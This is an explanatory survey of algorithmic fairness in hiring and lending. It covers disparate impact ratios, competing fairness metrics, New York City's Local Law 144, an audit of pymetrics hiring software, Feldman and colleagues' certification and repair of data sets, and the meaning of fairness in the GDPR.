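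*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, reports a ratio below 0.8 in one of 34 comparisons. An agent running on Anthropic's model Sonnet chose 50% of candidates when they had names typical of white men and 64.6% of the same candidates when they had names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.774. The test used only 24 invented profiles, and *AgentFairBench* presents the result as a reason to look further, not as a finding about a deployed system.

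With large samples, the significance test becomes less helpful than the ratio. If an employer with 20,000 female and 20,000 male applicants selects 48% of the women and 50% of the men, the ratio is 0.96, but z is about 4. The gap is almost certainly real but small, though it still means 400 fewer women than men are selected. A z-score combines the size of the gap with the amount of data, while the ratio doesn't reflect the amount of data, so it makes sense to report both, along with the raw counts.

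### Why a perfect classifier can fail

Suppose the employer buys a test that selects exactly the qualified applicants, 120 of the 400 women and 300 of the 600 men. The ratio is 0.60 even though the test makes no mistakes. DI depends only on whom the employer selects, so a difference in qualification rates can produce the same ratio as a prejudiced test.

Researchers have therefore proposed measures that take the true outcome into account. The *equal opportunity difference* (EOD) compares the groups only among people who deserve the favourable decision:

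EOD = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, advantaged group) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, disadvantaged group)

Here Ŷ = 1 means the employer selects the person, and Y = 1 means the person is qualified. The flawless test has an EOD of zero.

A score is *calibrated* if it means the same thing in every group, so that about 70 in 100 women and about 70 in 100 men with a score of 0.7 are qualified. The two-score software is calibrated. For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is that the same share of selected people is qualified in each group.

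The table compares three ways of choosing from the same 1,000 applicants. In the last row, the employer knows exactly who is qualified but selects 42% of each sex.

| Method | Women selected | Men selected | DI | Qualified women who are selected | Qualified men who are selected | Selected women who are qualified | Selected men who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless test | 120 | 300 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
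| Two-score software | 80 | 360 | 0.33 | 47% | 84% | 70% | 70% |
| Equal selection rates | 168 | 252 | 1 | 100% | 84% | 71% | 100% |

No row has equal numbers everywhere, and no cleverer algorithm could produce one. There are two ways to work out what share of a group is both qualified and selected. One is to multiply the share who are qualified (the *base rate*) by the share of qualified people whom the employer selects. The other is to multiply the selection rate by the share of selected people who are qualified. The results must be equal, so

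selection rate = base rate × (share of qualified people selected) / (share of selected people qualified)

If both shares on the right are the same for women and men, the ratio of their selection rates equals the ratio of their base rates, which is 0.60 here. The employer can raise DI to 1 only by letting at least one of those shares differ between the sexes.

Equal opportunity can conflict with calibration in the same way. The two-score software finds 84% of the qualified men and 47% of the qualified women, an EOD of 37 points. To find 84% of the qualified women, the employer would have to select 224 women with a score of 0.2, and only a third of the selected women would be qualified. The employer would also be using a different cut-off for each sex, which the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids for employment tests in the US.

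The measures sometimes agree in practice. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) compared nine variants with a reference version by how often candidates kept their place on the shortlist. The ratios ranged from 0.84 to 0.92, which showed no disparate impact, and neither did the measure restricted to well-qualified candidates.

### Should selection rates be equal?

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that equal selection rates are a poor goal wherever the groups really differ. If the true rates in the population have a ratio of 0.4, they say, an accurate model of this population can't achieve a ratio above 0.4. Raising the ratio further makes the decisions fit the facts less well, and at some point a quota would achieve the same result without machine learning. In the worked example, equalising the rates takes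 places from 48 qualified men and gives them to 48 unqualified women. In lending, the policy may also hurt the people it is meant to help, if they are approved for loans and then default.

An employer could also easily achieve equal selection rates in bad faith by choosing men carefully and women at random. The ratio would be 1, but most of the selected women would be unqualified, and their later performance might seem to confirm the employer's prejudice against women.

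Poe and El Mestari go too far when they write that accuracy and equal rates always conflict where groups differ. Replacing the two-score software with the flawless test raises the ratio from 0.33 to 0.60 and eliminates every error. A low ratio can come partly from a lack of information about the disadvantaged group, in which case better information improves both the ratio and accuracy. In this example, only raising the ratio above 0.60 requires giving up accuracy.

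The main argument for equal rates is that the labels may not be true. "Qualified" often means that someone once hired or promoted a similar person. The hiring software company pymetrics, whose decisions Bommasani and colleagues studied, trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in pymetrics's own database. If a firm had hired few Black workers for reasons unrelated to ability, a model that predicted its staff perfectly would reproduce that imbalance. Feldman and colleagues similarly argue that lower accuracy may be the desired result if the accuracy came from past discrimination. Others defend equal rates even when the labels are right, because they think a history of injustice caused the differences in qualifications and that decisions based on those differences prolong the injustice.

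DI also has a practical advantage over EOD, since a lender can calculate it from just its decisions and the applicants' groups. The lender can't calculate EOD for all its applicants, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

How much weight equal rates deserve therefore depends a good deal on the label. Repayment is a fact about the borrower, although the lender only sees it for approved loans. Because a manager's rating is an opinion, a model's agreement with it is much weaker evidence that a low ratio is justified.

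### More than two groups

When there are more than two groups, the analyst must choose which group's selection rate to use as the denominator. Feldman and colleagues use a default group, normally the majority, whereas the federal guidelines use the group with the highest rate. Suppose an employer selects 40% of white applicants, who are the majority, 50% of Asian applicants and 36% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.90 relative to white applicants and 0.72 relative to Asian applicants. Using the highest rate follows the guidelines more closely, but a very small group can distort the result. If the employer selects four of the five applicants from a small group, that group's rate is 80%, and every group with a rate below 64% fails the four-fifths test.

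Checking sex and race separately can hide a gap completely. An employer might have 100 applicants from each of four groups and select 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. Women and men both have a selection rate of 50%, and so do Black and white applicants, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1. But white women are selected at 0.67 times the rate of white men, and Black men at 0.67 times the rate of Black women.

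Such intersections soon become too small for statistical testing. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how many people in a group of a given size must get the unfavourable decision before the result is significant. For very small groups, even refusing everyone isn't enough. If an employer refuses half of all applicants, it will refuse everyone in a group of four by chance one time in sixteen, which is above the usual 5% limit. If it refuses 90% of applicants, a group needs at least 29 members before refusing all of them is significant.

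### The choice of applicant pool

The selection rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. In the worked example, the employer selected 120 of 400 women. Suppose a discouraging advertisement had stopped 160 of the unsuccessful women from applying. The employer would then have selected 120 of 240 women, or 50%, and the ratio would have risen from 0.60 to 1, even though the same number of women got jobs.

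Pooling different jobs can hide gaps too. Bommasani and colleagues imagine software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The overall selection rates might be equal, even though each sex is excluded from one of the jobs, so they calculate a ratio for each position. Conditional demographic disparity, which researchers have proposed for EU law, similarly compares groups within categories such as the type of job.

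### "The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact"

Watkins and colleagues object that a ratio below 0.8 proves nothing in court. They also trace how the regulation became the formula. The original rule sets out what certain federal agencies should regard as evidence in employment cases. Computer scientists dropped the reference to agencies, replaced "evidence" with a definition, extended the rule from jobs to any decision, reduced several groups to two, and used the majority as the comparison group instead of the group with the highest rate. Watkins and colleagues call this "epistemic trespassing", in which experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence.

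A survey in February 2022 found that six of seven widely used toolkits for checking the fairness of models suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas also applied it to other measures, such as false positive rates. The documentation for pymetrics' Audit-AI described 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but one data scientist who looked for one there took the 80% from IBM's toolkit instead. A company may mistakenly conclude from a ratio of 0.82 that it has complied with the law. Some employers have made the opposite mistake and discarded tests that failed the rule even if the tests were objective, according to *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025).

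Some of this criticism is unfair to Feldman and his co-authors. They gave several caveats, most of which the toolkits omit: the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", business necessity can excuse a disparity, and their definition ignores statistical significance and the wider pool of possible applicants.

Watkins and her co-authors also prefer significance tests, as courts do. But a large employer that relied on those alone would be alerted to every trivial gap, such as 48% against 50%. Monitoring software needs a measure of the gap's size, and the ratio is a reasonable one if nobody treats it as a legal finding. Their request that people stop calling the ratio "disparate impact" is harder to reject, because Fairlearn's name for it, "selection rate ratio", is accurate and just as easy to use.

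### The ratio in lending

American lenders use the same formula under the name *adverse impact ratio*. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), they calculate it to establish whether a model has a disparate impact, and can then search for a less discriminatory alternative, which is a model with a better ratio that still meets the lender's business objective. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart but writes in a personal capacity. Some lawyers and researchers argue that a lender may reject the alternative if the groups differ in creditworthiness and the new model is less accurate. This is the same problem as with the perfect classifier, and whether the lender may reject the alternative depends on how much accuracy it would lose.

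Lenders seldom know their applicants' ethnic origin and usually estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds further error to the ratio. The 0.8 threshold has also spread to lending. Watkins and her co-authors describe a commercial mortgage monitor that sorts ratios into three bands: below 80%, from 80% to 90%, and above 90%.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The ratio is compulsory in New York City. Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the results are public. Employers must also notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

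The auditor must calculate an "impact ratio". The city's rules, published online by American Legal Publishing, define this as the selection rate of a category divided by that of the most selected category. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) describes these calculations as consistent with the federal guidelines. The notice takes its sex and race categories from the EEO-1, the federal form that the EEOC now wants to abolish. Auditors must also cover combinations of sex and race, so an audit would catch the example of white women and white men. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied.

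Many tools produce a score instead of a selection. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper about the law's metrics, argues that this can miss differences elsewhere in the distribution. In the bell-curve example, with 400 women and 600 men, the published ratio would be about 0.65 because it is calculated at the median, but if the employer interviews only the top tenth, the ratio for interviews is about 0.38.

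Employers also have considerable freedom over the data. They may leave out certain periods if they disclose it, and the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole process around it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, for example by producing a score that is the most important factor in the decision.

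In December 2025 the State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). This may be changing now that the department has a bigger budget and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

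### A 2026 audit of hiring software

Bommasani and colleagues had access to about 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people submitted through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. The software then recommended some of them, and the 156 employers probably rejected most of the rest. The games contained no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

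Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between Black and white applicants, is 0.90, which is well above the threshold. The company's researchers had reached a similar result.

The results changed when the auditors examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant, with a correction for running hundreds of tests. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful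 group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

An audit under Local Law 144 could miss all of this, because the city's example appears to merge data from several employers into one table. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators require a ratio for each position.

Their audit covers only the first step of a disparate impact case. They had no data on how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't tell whether the games were a valid test or whether a less discriminatory one was available. They also had to leave out the roughly 60% of applicants whose race was missing from the data. They think the true adverse impact is higher than they measured, partly because many positions had too few applicants of known race to analyse.

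## Testing a data set for disparate impact and repairing it

Calculating a disparate impact ratio requires a set of decisions. An employer that is still choosing its software has none yet, and an outside auditor may not get to see the decisions. Feldman and colleagues therefore designed a test for potential disparate impact in the applicants' data and a way to change data that fail the test.

"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" describes the test with two characters. Alice hires people with an algorithm that doesn't use sex as an input, and Bob has to check the algorithm without seeing it. Bob tries to guess each applicant's sex from the features that the algorithm uses. If nobody could do better than chance, no algorithm that uses only those features can have disparate impact, including Alice's, because a rule that selected men at a higher rate would help Bob guess who is a man.

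### The balanced error rate

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of Bob's guesses. If 90% of the applicants are men, he can say "man" every time and be right 90% of the time without learning anything from the features. Feldman and colleagues instead use the *balanced error rate* (BER), the average of his error rates on the two groups:

BER = ½ × [P(guess "man" | woman) + P(guess "woman" | man)]

If Bob always says "man", he is wrong about every woman and right about every man, so his BER is 0.5, the same as if he tossed a coin. If he always guesses correctly, his BER is 0.

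BER is connected to disparate impact because Bob can use each hiring decision to guess the applicant's sex. For the employer that selects 30% of the women and 50% of the men, he could guess that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. He would be wrong about 30% of the women and 50% of the men, so his BER would be 0.40.

More generally, let β be the women's selection rate and π the men's. Bob's BER is then (β + 1 − π)/2. The disparate impact ratio is 0.8 or lower whenever π is at least 1.25β, and putting this into the formula gives

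BER ≤ ½ − β/8

For β = 0.30 the threshold is 0.4625. Bob's 0.40 is below it, so the features leak enough information about sex to allow disparate impact.

Conversely, if an employer can predict sex with a BER below the threshold, hiring everyone predicted to be a man would produce disparate impact. Few employers would do this on purpose. A data set that fails the test therefore makes disparate impact possible, but a particular model trained on it may still have a good ratio.

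The test gets weaker as β falls. If a scholarship goes to 2% of the women and 4% of the men, the ratio is 0.5, but Bob's BER is 0.49 and the threshold is 0.4975. Even with 10,000 people in each group, chance can easily move a measured BER by 0.0035, more than the distance between the threshold and guessing. Feldman and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by interviewing many women it doesn't intend to hire, which lowers β. But this also lowers the ratio, so the tactic would work only against someone who can't see the hiring decisions.

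### Certifying a data set

The certification procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, giving errors on the two groups equal weight even if one group is much smaller. Feldman and colleagues use a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups.
2. Measure the model's BER.
3. Estimate β from the data, using the lowest plausible value if it is uncertain, and calculate the threshold.
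4. If the BER is above the threshold, certify the data set as free of disparate impact.

The certificate is only as reliable as the model in the first step, because a crude model may miss a leak that a better one would find. But any advance in machine learning that helps hiring software pick up subtle proxies also helps Bob detect them.

The certificate also holds only for classifiers that select women at least as often as the β in the calculation, although it is supposed to cover every possible classifier. β differs from one classifier to another, as *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) makes explicit in its version of the theorem. Suppose the best possible BER is 0.47. With β = 0.30, the data set passes. If the employer then uses the same features to fill a few senior posts and selects 4% of the women and 10% of the men, the BER of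 those decisions is also 0.47, but the ratio is 0.4.

### Total variation distance

How well Bob could possibly do depends on how much the two groups' features overlap. The *total variation distance*, d, measures this. It is the largest gap between the groups that any yes-or-no question about the features can produce. In this invented example, the only feature is an income band:

| Income band | Women | Men |
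|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% |
| High | 20% | 40% |

Adding up the differences between the columns and halving the total gives d, which is 20 percentage points. A lender that approves only the high band approves 20% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 0.5. If it approves the middle band as well, the rates are 50% and 70%, and the ratio is 0.71. Under both rules the gap is 20 points, the largest that the feature allows.

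Del Barrio and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable BER is ½(1 − d), which is 0.40 here. Farokhi (2021), in *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter*, proves that the gap in outcomes between two groups is at most 2d, whatever the model. (Farokhi calls this gap "disparate impact", but it is a difference between rates, not a ratio.) The formula for the lowest BER implies that the gap can't exceed d, which is half Farokhi's bound.

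### Repairing the data

If a data set fails, Alice can ask for a repaired version. The repair takes one numerical feature at a time and ranks each person within their own group. For each rank, it takes the median of the groups' values and gives it to everyone at that rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. Afterwards the feature has the same distribution in every group, and people keep their order within their own group. The repair leaves the labels unchanged so that a model can still learn from them.

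Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with made-up scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. The women's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and the men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75.

| Position within own group | Man's score | Woman's score | Repaired score |
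|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 300 | 350 | 325 |
| At the mean | 400 | 550 | 475 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 500 | 750 | 625 |

The paper puts the people in the last row at the 95th percentile, but their scores are two standard deviations above the mean, which is the 97.7th percentile. At the true 95th percentile, the scores are about 482 for men and 714 for women, and the repaired score is about 598.

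Full repair discards information, so Alice may prefer to move each value only a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. With λ = 0.5, the man with 500 gets 562.5 and the woman with 750 gets 687.5. This is the *geometric* version of partial repair. A *combinatorial* version moves people through the groups' existing values instead of creating new ones, but it can change the order within a group. The two versions gave similar results in the experiments.

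Partial repair can achieve little. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly between 200 and 300 and the other's between 700 and 800. After 80% of the repair, the ranges are 400 to 500 and 500 to 600, so Bob can still tell which group practically everyone belongs to. Del Barrio and colleagues give a similar example and suggest *random repair*, which fully repairs the records of a randomly chosen fraction λ of people and leaves the rest unchanged. The total variation distance between the groups is then at most 1 − λ. However, two applicants of the same sex with identical records can get different decisions by chance.

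Farokhi looks for the repair that changes the data as little as possible while keeping d below a chosen limit. The search is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Farokhi applied it to working hours and education in the Adult census data, where men tend to work longer hours. With a limit of 0.1, the distributions for men and women became very similar at long hours, but women still dominated the shorter ones. With a limit of zero, the two distributions were identical.

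### The experiments

Feldman and colleagues tested certification and repair on three data sets:

- The Ricci data hold the scores of 118 firefighters who took the promotion exams behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The researchers compared white candidates with all others and treated everyone with a combined score of at least 70% as promoted.
- The German credit data describe 1,000 people with good or bad credit. The protected attribute is age, split at 25 because earlier researchers had found the most discrimination there.
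- The Adult data cover 48,842 people. The task is to predict who has a high income, and the protected attribute is sex.

They made 21 versions of each data set, the original and ten levels of each kind of repair, and used three standard learning algorithms to measure the results. Certification worked well. No version that passed had a ratio far below 0.8, although a few were slightly below, probably because of errors in estimating β. Every version that failed had at least one classifier with a ratio near or below 0.8.

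Repair made some data sets much less useful than others. The researchers measured usefulness as one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the labels. Full repair reduced this from about 74% to 72% on the Adult data, but from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing, on the German credit data. The researchers suspect the German result reflects the data rather than their method, since other methods also lost accuracy there. On the Ricci data, repair also raised the ratio above 0.8, but the loss of usefulness means little because the researchers had no independent measure of who deserved promotion. They counted the original exam results as correct, so any change to who passed was an error by definition.

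Repairing the Adult data for sex and race together reduced their utility about as much as repairing them for whichever of the two caused the larger loss on its own. This is encouraging, though smaller data sets may not have enough people in each combination of sex and race.

The paper also reports better accuracy than three earlier methods at any given level of fairness on the German and Adult data. Repair doesn't account for all of this improvement. Even without repair, the researchers' logistic regression, a standard statistical model, was fairer and more accurate than the one in the earlier work, perhaps because they had weighted the two outcomes equally.

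### Other ways to reduce a gap

Repair is a *pre-processing* method, meaning that it changes the data before training. Another is *reweighing*, which changes how much each record counts without changing any of its values. In the example, 120 of the 400 women and 300 of the 600 men are qualified. Reweighing would count each qualified woman as 1.4 people and each qualified man as 0.84. With corresponding weights for the unqualified applicants, 42% of each sex would then count as qualified.

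*In-processing* changes the learning algorithm, for example by making it minimise a penalty for gaps between groups as well as its errors. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* points out that methods that use the protected attribute only in training can still treat the groups differently through proxies. For example, a model might raise women's selection rate by favouring people with a feature that is more common among women. This helps men who have the feature and hurts women who don't.

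*Post-processing* leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its decisions, typically by setting a different cut-off for each group. It is the simplest approach and seems to work at least as well as the others. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models and found that adjusting the cut-offs of the most accurate one matched or outperformed every other method they tried. They compared error rates, not selection rates, and didn't include Feldman's repair. But Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove more generally, including for selection rates, that the best possible compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's goals always amount to group-specific cut-offs on the probability of success, whichever type of method produces them.

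Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that pre-processing outperforms post-processing under mild conditions. But the post-processing they study uses only the model's final yes-or-no decision, so it can't move a cut-off on the underlying score.

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compared eight methods on artificial records generated to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Feldman's repair hardly reduced the gaps, reweighing did better, and post-processing generally offered the best compromise. This is weak evidence against Feldman's repair, because Angelozzi and Arcolezi think their data preparation didn't meet the repair's requirements.

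### Objections to repair

Repair may count as treating people differently by group. In the SAT example, a single pass mark of 625 on the repaired scores is equivalent to pass marks of 500 for men and 750 for women on the original scores. A woman who scored 625 gets a repaired score of about 531 and fails, while a man who scored 500 passes. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 therefore prevents US employers from repairing employment test scores this way.

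Repair has a precedent in the US Employment Service, which used to tell employers how applicants ranked on its General Aptitude Test Battery among people of their own racial or ethnic group. A committee of the National Academies recommended that score adjustments continue to play a role, possibly in this form, but the 1991 Act ended the practice. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) advises against rescaling each feature within each group, a method closely related to repair, partly because of this controversy and partly because the rescaling had little effect.

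Outside employment tests, the law is less clear. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) argues that using a protected attribute in an algorithm isn't automatically disparate treatment, because an algorithm has no intent. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) takes a stricter view and counts it as disparate treatment even when a neural network infers people's sex or race and shifts its cut-offs accordingly.

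Feldman and colleagues acknowledge the problem that *Ricci* poses for any repair. They suggest that Alice could rank people within another category that correlates with the protected attribute. Texas does something similar when it admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas, which brings in students from schools with different racial make-ups without considering anyone's race. A repair based on schools is less exact than one based on race, because each school has pupils of several races.

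The same suggestion partly answers another objection, that repair needs the attribute whose influence it is meant to remove. Alice has to know each new applicant's sex to find their rank, whereas reweighing needs it only for the training data. Khodadadian and colleagues show that a pre-processing method can work without the attribute, but that having it can significantly improve the results.

A more technical weakness is that the repair treats each feature separately. For example, a data set might have two yes-or-no features, each of which is "yes" for half the women and half the men, but the two answers always match for men and always differ for women. Each feature already has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing, and the two features together still reveal everyone's sex.

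In practice the leak may be small. Del Barrio and colleagues trained a logistic regression on five numerical features of the Adult data. On about 2,500 other people, its disparate impact ratio was 0.50. Repairing those people's features one at a time raised the ratio to 0.94, and repairing all five jointly raised it to 1. The joint repair also gave a lower error rate, 20.8% compared with 21.3%. But it splits one person's record into several weighted versions, which could lead to different decisions about the same applicant. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) finds that joint repairs based on neural networks tend to preserve accuracy but leave part of the gap, while older methods tend to close the gap but lose accuracy.

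Repair can also reduce accuracy. Poe and El Mestari object that removing group differences from data makes the data reflect "a false world". Whether this objection is fair depends on why the groups differ. If women in the SAT example scored higher only because more of them had private tutors, a man and a woman at the same rank within their own groups may be equally able, and the repaired score is the better measure. If the scores reflect real differences in what people have learned, repair destroys useful information. No one can tell from the data alone which explanation is right. Feldman and colleagues don't regard every loss of measured accuracy as a real loss, but they offer partial repair for anyone who thinks full repair loses too much accuracy.

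### What the test has to do with privacy

Bob's guessing game is also a privacy attack. If a lender's features reveal ethnic origin with a BER of 0.05, the lender in effect holds a record of its applicants' ethnic origin, even if it never asked. A thief who steals the file can infer it, and so can the lender's own model. Farokhi shows that anyone who tries to guess the attribute must have an error rate of at least ½(1 − d) on one of the groups. When d is zero, no guess is better than a coin toss and no model can select the groups at different rates, so hiding the attribute completely would serve both privacy and fairness. (t-closeness, a standard for anonymised data, similarly limits how much a group of records can reveal about a sensitive attribute.)

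Even when Feldman's repair works perfectly on the features, it doesn't hide the attribute completely, because it doesn't change the labels. In the Adult data, high incomes are much more common among men, so guessing that every high earner is a man and everyone else is a woman gives a BER of about 0.40, however thoroughly the features are repaired. A lender can prevent this leak by leaving the labels out of the data it shares. But it still needs each applicant's sex or ethnic origin to carry out the repair, so the attribute stays in its files even though the model no longer receives it.

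## What fairness means in the GDPR and why it is a core principle

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires organisations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner", but it doesn't define "fairly". It also gives no benchmark for the disparate impact ratio, so a European lender whose model has a ratio of 0.75 has no figure in the GDPR to compare it with. Regulators, courts and scholars have had to work out what "fairly" adds to the other two requirements, and they disagree about whether it covers differences between groups.

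### The text

Article 5(1)(a), which contains the phrase above, and Article 8(2) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights are both binding. The Charter has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, and it requires personal data to "be processed fairly for specified purposes" and on the basis of consent or another ground laid down by law.

The GDPR also has 173 recitals, which are numbered paragraphs that come before the articles and give the reasons for them. *Substantive fairness in the GDPR* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) explains that a recital has no independent legal force but can help a court interpret an ambiguous article. In the European Union's official text, Recital 39 begins "Any processing of personal data should be lawful and fair", and the next sentence is about transparency. Recital 75 lists discrimination among the harms that processing can cause.

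Recital 71 comes closest to what computer scientists mean by fairness. It concerns profiling and automated decisions, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. To make profiling fair and transparent, controllers should "use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures", correct inaccuracies and keep the risk of errors low. They should also prevent discriminatory effects based on ethnic or racial origin, health or genetic status, religion, political opinion, trade union membership or sexual orientation. The list closely follows the GDPR's special categories of data, so it omits sex and age and offers less help to a woman disadvantaged by a credit model than to a member of an ethnic minority.

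The passage on discrimination originally contained a drafting error. The 2016 version, which Better Regulation reproduces, required controllers to secure personal data in a way "that prevents, inter alia, discriminatory effects", and so treated discrimination as a problem of data security. The EU published a correction on 23 May 2018, two days before the GDPR began to apply. The current wording, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, makes preventing discriminatory effects a separate task from securing data.

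### From the codes of the 1970s to the GDPR

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice. The code would ban secret record systems and let people see their records, correct them and prevent their reuse for other purposes without consent. Organisations would also have to make sure that the data were reliable. Fairness in this sense meant keeping records openly and carefully, and the code had no rule about how decisions turned out for different groups.

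In the same year, the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, adopted a resolution on private data banks. It opposed obtaining information by "fraudulent or unfair means" and recommended that organisations generally not record information that might lead to "unfair discrimination", or at least not pass it on. So Europeans connected data protection with discrimination very early, and their remedy was to keep the data out of the file. That remedy makes sense for a clerk who can discriminate only by what is written on a card, but much less sense for a model that can use proxies for the missing data.

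Later texts widened the duty. In 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries, issued guidelines under which organisations should obtain data by "lawful and fair means", which covered only collection. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108, extended fairness to what organisations do with data afterwards. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive required member states to ensure that organisations processed data "fairly and lawfully", and one of its recitals connected fairness with giving people full information.

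The GDPR then made transparency a separate requirement. This is some evidence that fairness means more than openness, since otherwise the addition would have been unnecessary. It isn't conclusive, because legislators often spell out what was already implied.

Häuselmann and Custers think that early data protection law concentrated on procedure because rules about how to collect and handle records seemed like enough protection in the early 1980s, when there were no interconnected databases and no large-scale automated processing.

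### Why fairness is a core principle

Fairness is a core principle mainly because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires it. EU legislators are reworking parts of the GDPR and could reword Article 5, but they couldn't drop the requirement of fair processing without also changing the Charter. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave goes further and argues that fairness "embraces and generates" the other principles of data protection law. On this view, rules on accuracy, security or storage periods are particular ways of treating people fairly. *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments* (Kasirzadeh and Clifford, 2021) cites Bygrave's argument with approval.

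Fairness also applies to every processing operation that the GDPR covers, whatever its legal basis. Article 6 lists six grounds that can make processing lawful, including consent, a contract with the person and the controller's legitimate interests. A lender needs one of them to score an applicant, but having one settles only the question of lawfulness. In the words of the ICO, working through a lawful basis "does not automatically make your processing fair". (EU and national legislation can restrict some of the principles for purposes such as public security, so the duty is not quite absolute. A company can't grant itself such an exemption.)

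Consent doesn't waive the duty to process data fairly. Suppose an applicant ticks a box agreeing to any scoring method the lender chooses. The lender may now have a legal basis, though even this is doubtful if the applicant had no real choice. It must still process the data fairly, because Article 5 contains no exception for people who have agreed to unfair treatment. The GDPR does make explicit consent an exception to its ban on processing special category data, so the drafters could have written a similar exception into Article 5.

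Breaches of the Article 5 principles also fall into the higher of the GDPR's two tiers of fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, according to lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*. Helbing adds that such general principles raise questions of legal certainty. A company facing fines that large can reasonably ask to know in advance what "fairly" requires.

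### Three readings and one credit model

A hypothetical lender scores applicants on income, debts and bank statements. It has a valid legal basis, and it tells every applicant which data it uses, how the score works and what happens if the score is low. The model approves 80% of applicants from the ethnic majority and 60% of those from a minority, so the disparate impact ratio is 0.75. Nobody intended the difference. Has the lender processed the data fairly?

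If fairness only means openness, the lender has processed its applicants' data fairly. Häuselmann and Custers attribute this reading to Sarah Eskens and to Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who point out that the GDPR doesn't define fairness and mentions it only in connection with lawfulness or transparency. Recital 60 gives this reading some support, because under it "fair and transparent processing" requires the controller to tell people about the processing, including any profiling and its consequences. The lender's applicants know all of this, so the minority's higher refusal rate would be a matter for equality law.

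Häuselmann and Custers object to the openness reading because a company can be completely transparent about using a discriminatory system. Its defenders could answer that data protection law doesn't have to prevent every injustice, particularly when another law exists for the purpose. The argument from the structure of the GDPR is harder to answer. Article 6 develops the requirement of lawfulness, and Articles 12 to 14 develop transparency. If fairness only repeated lawfulness or transparency, the legislator would have had no reason to list it separately.

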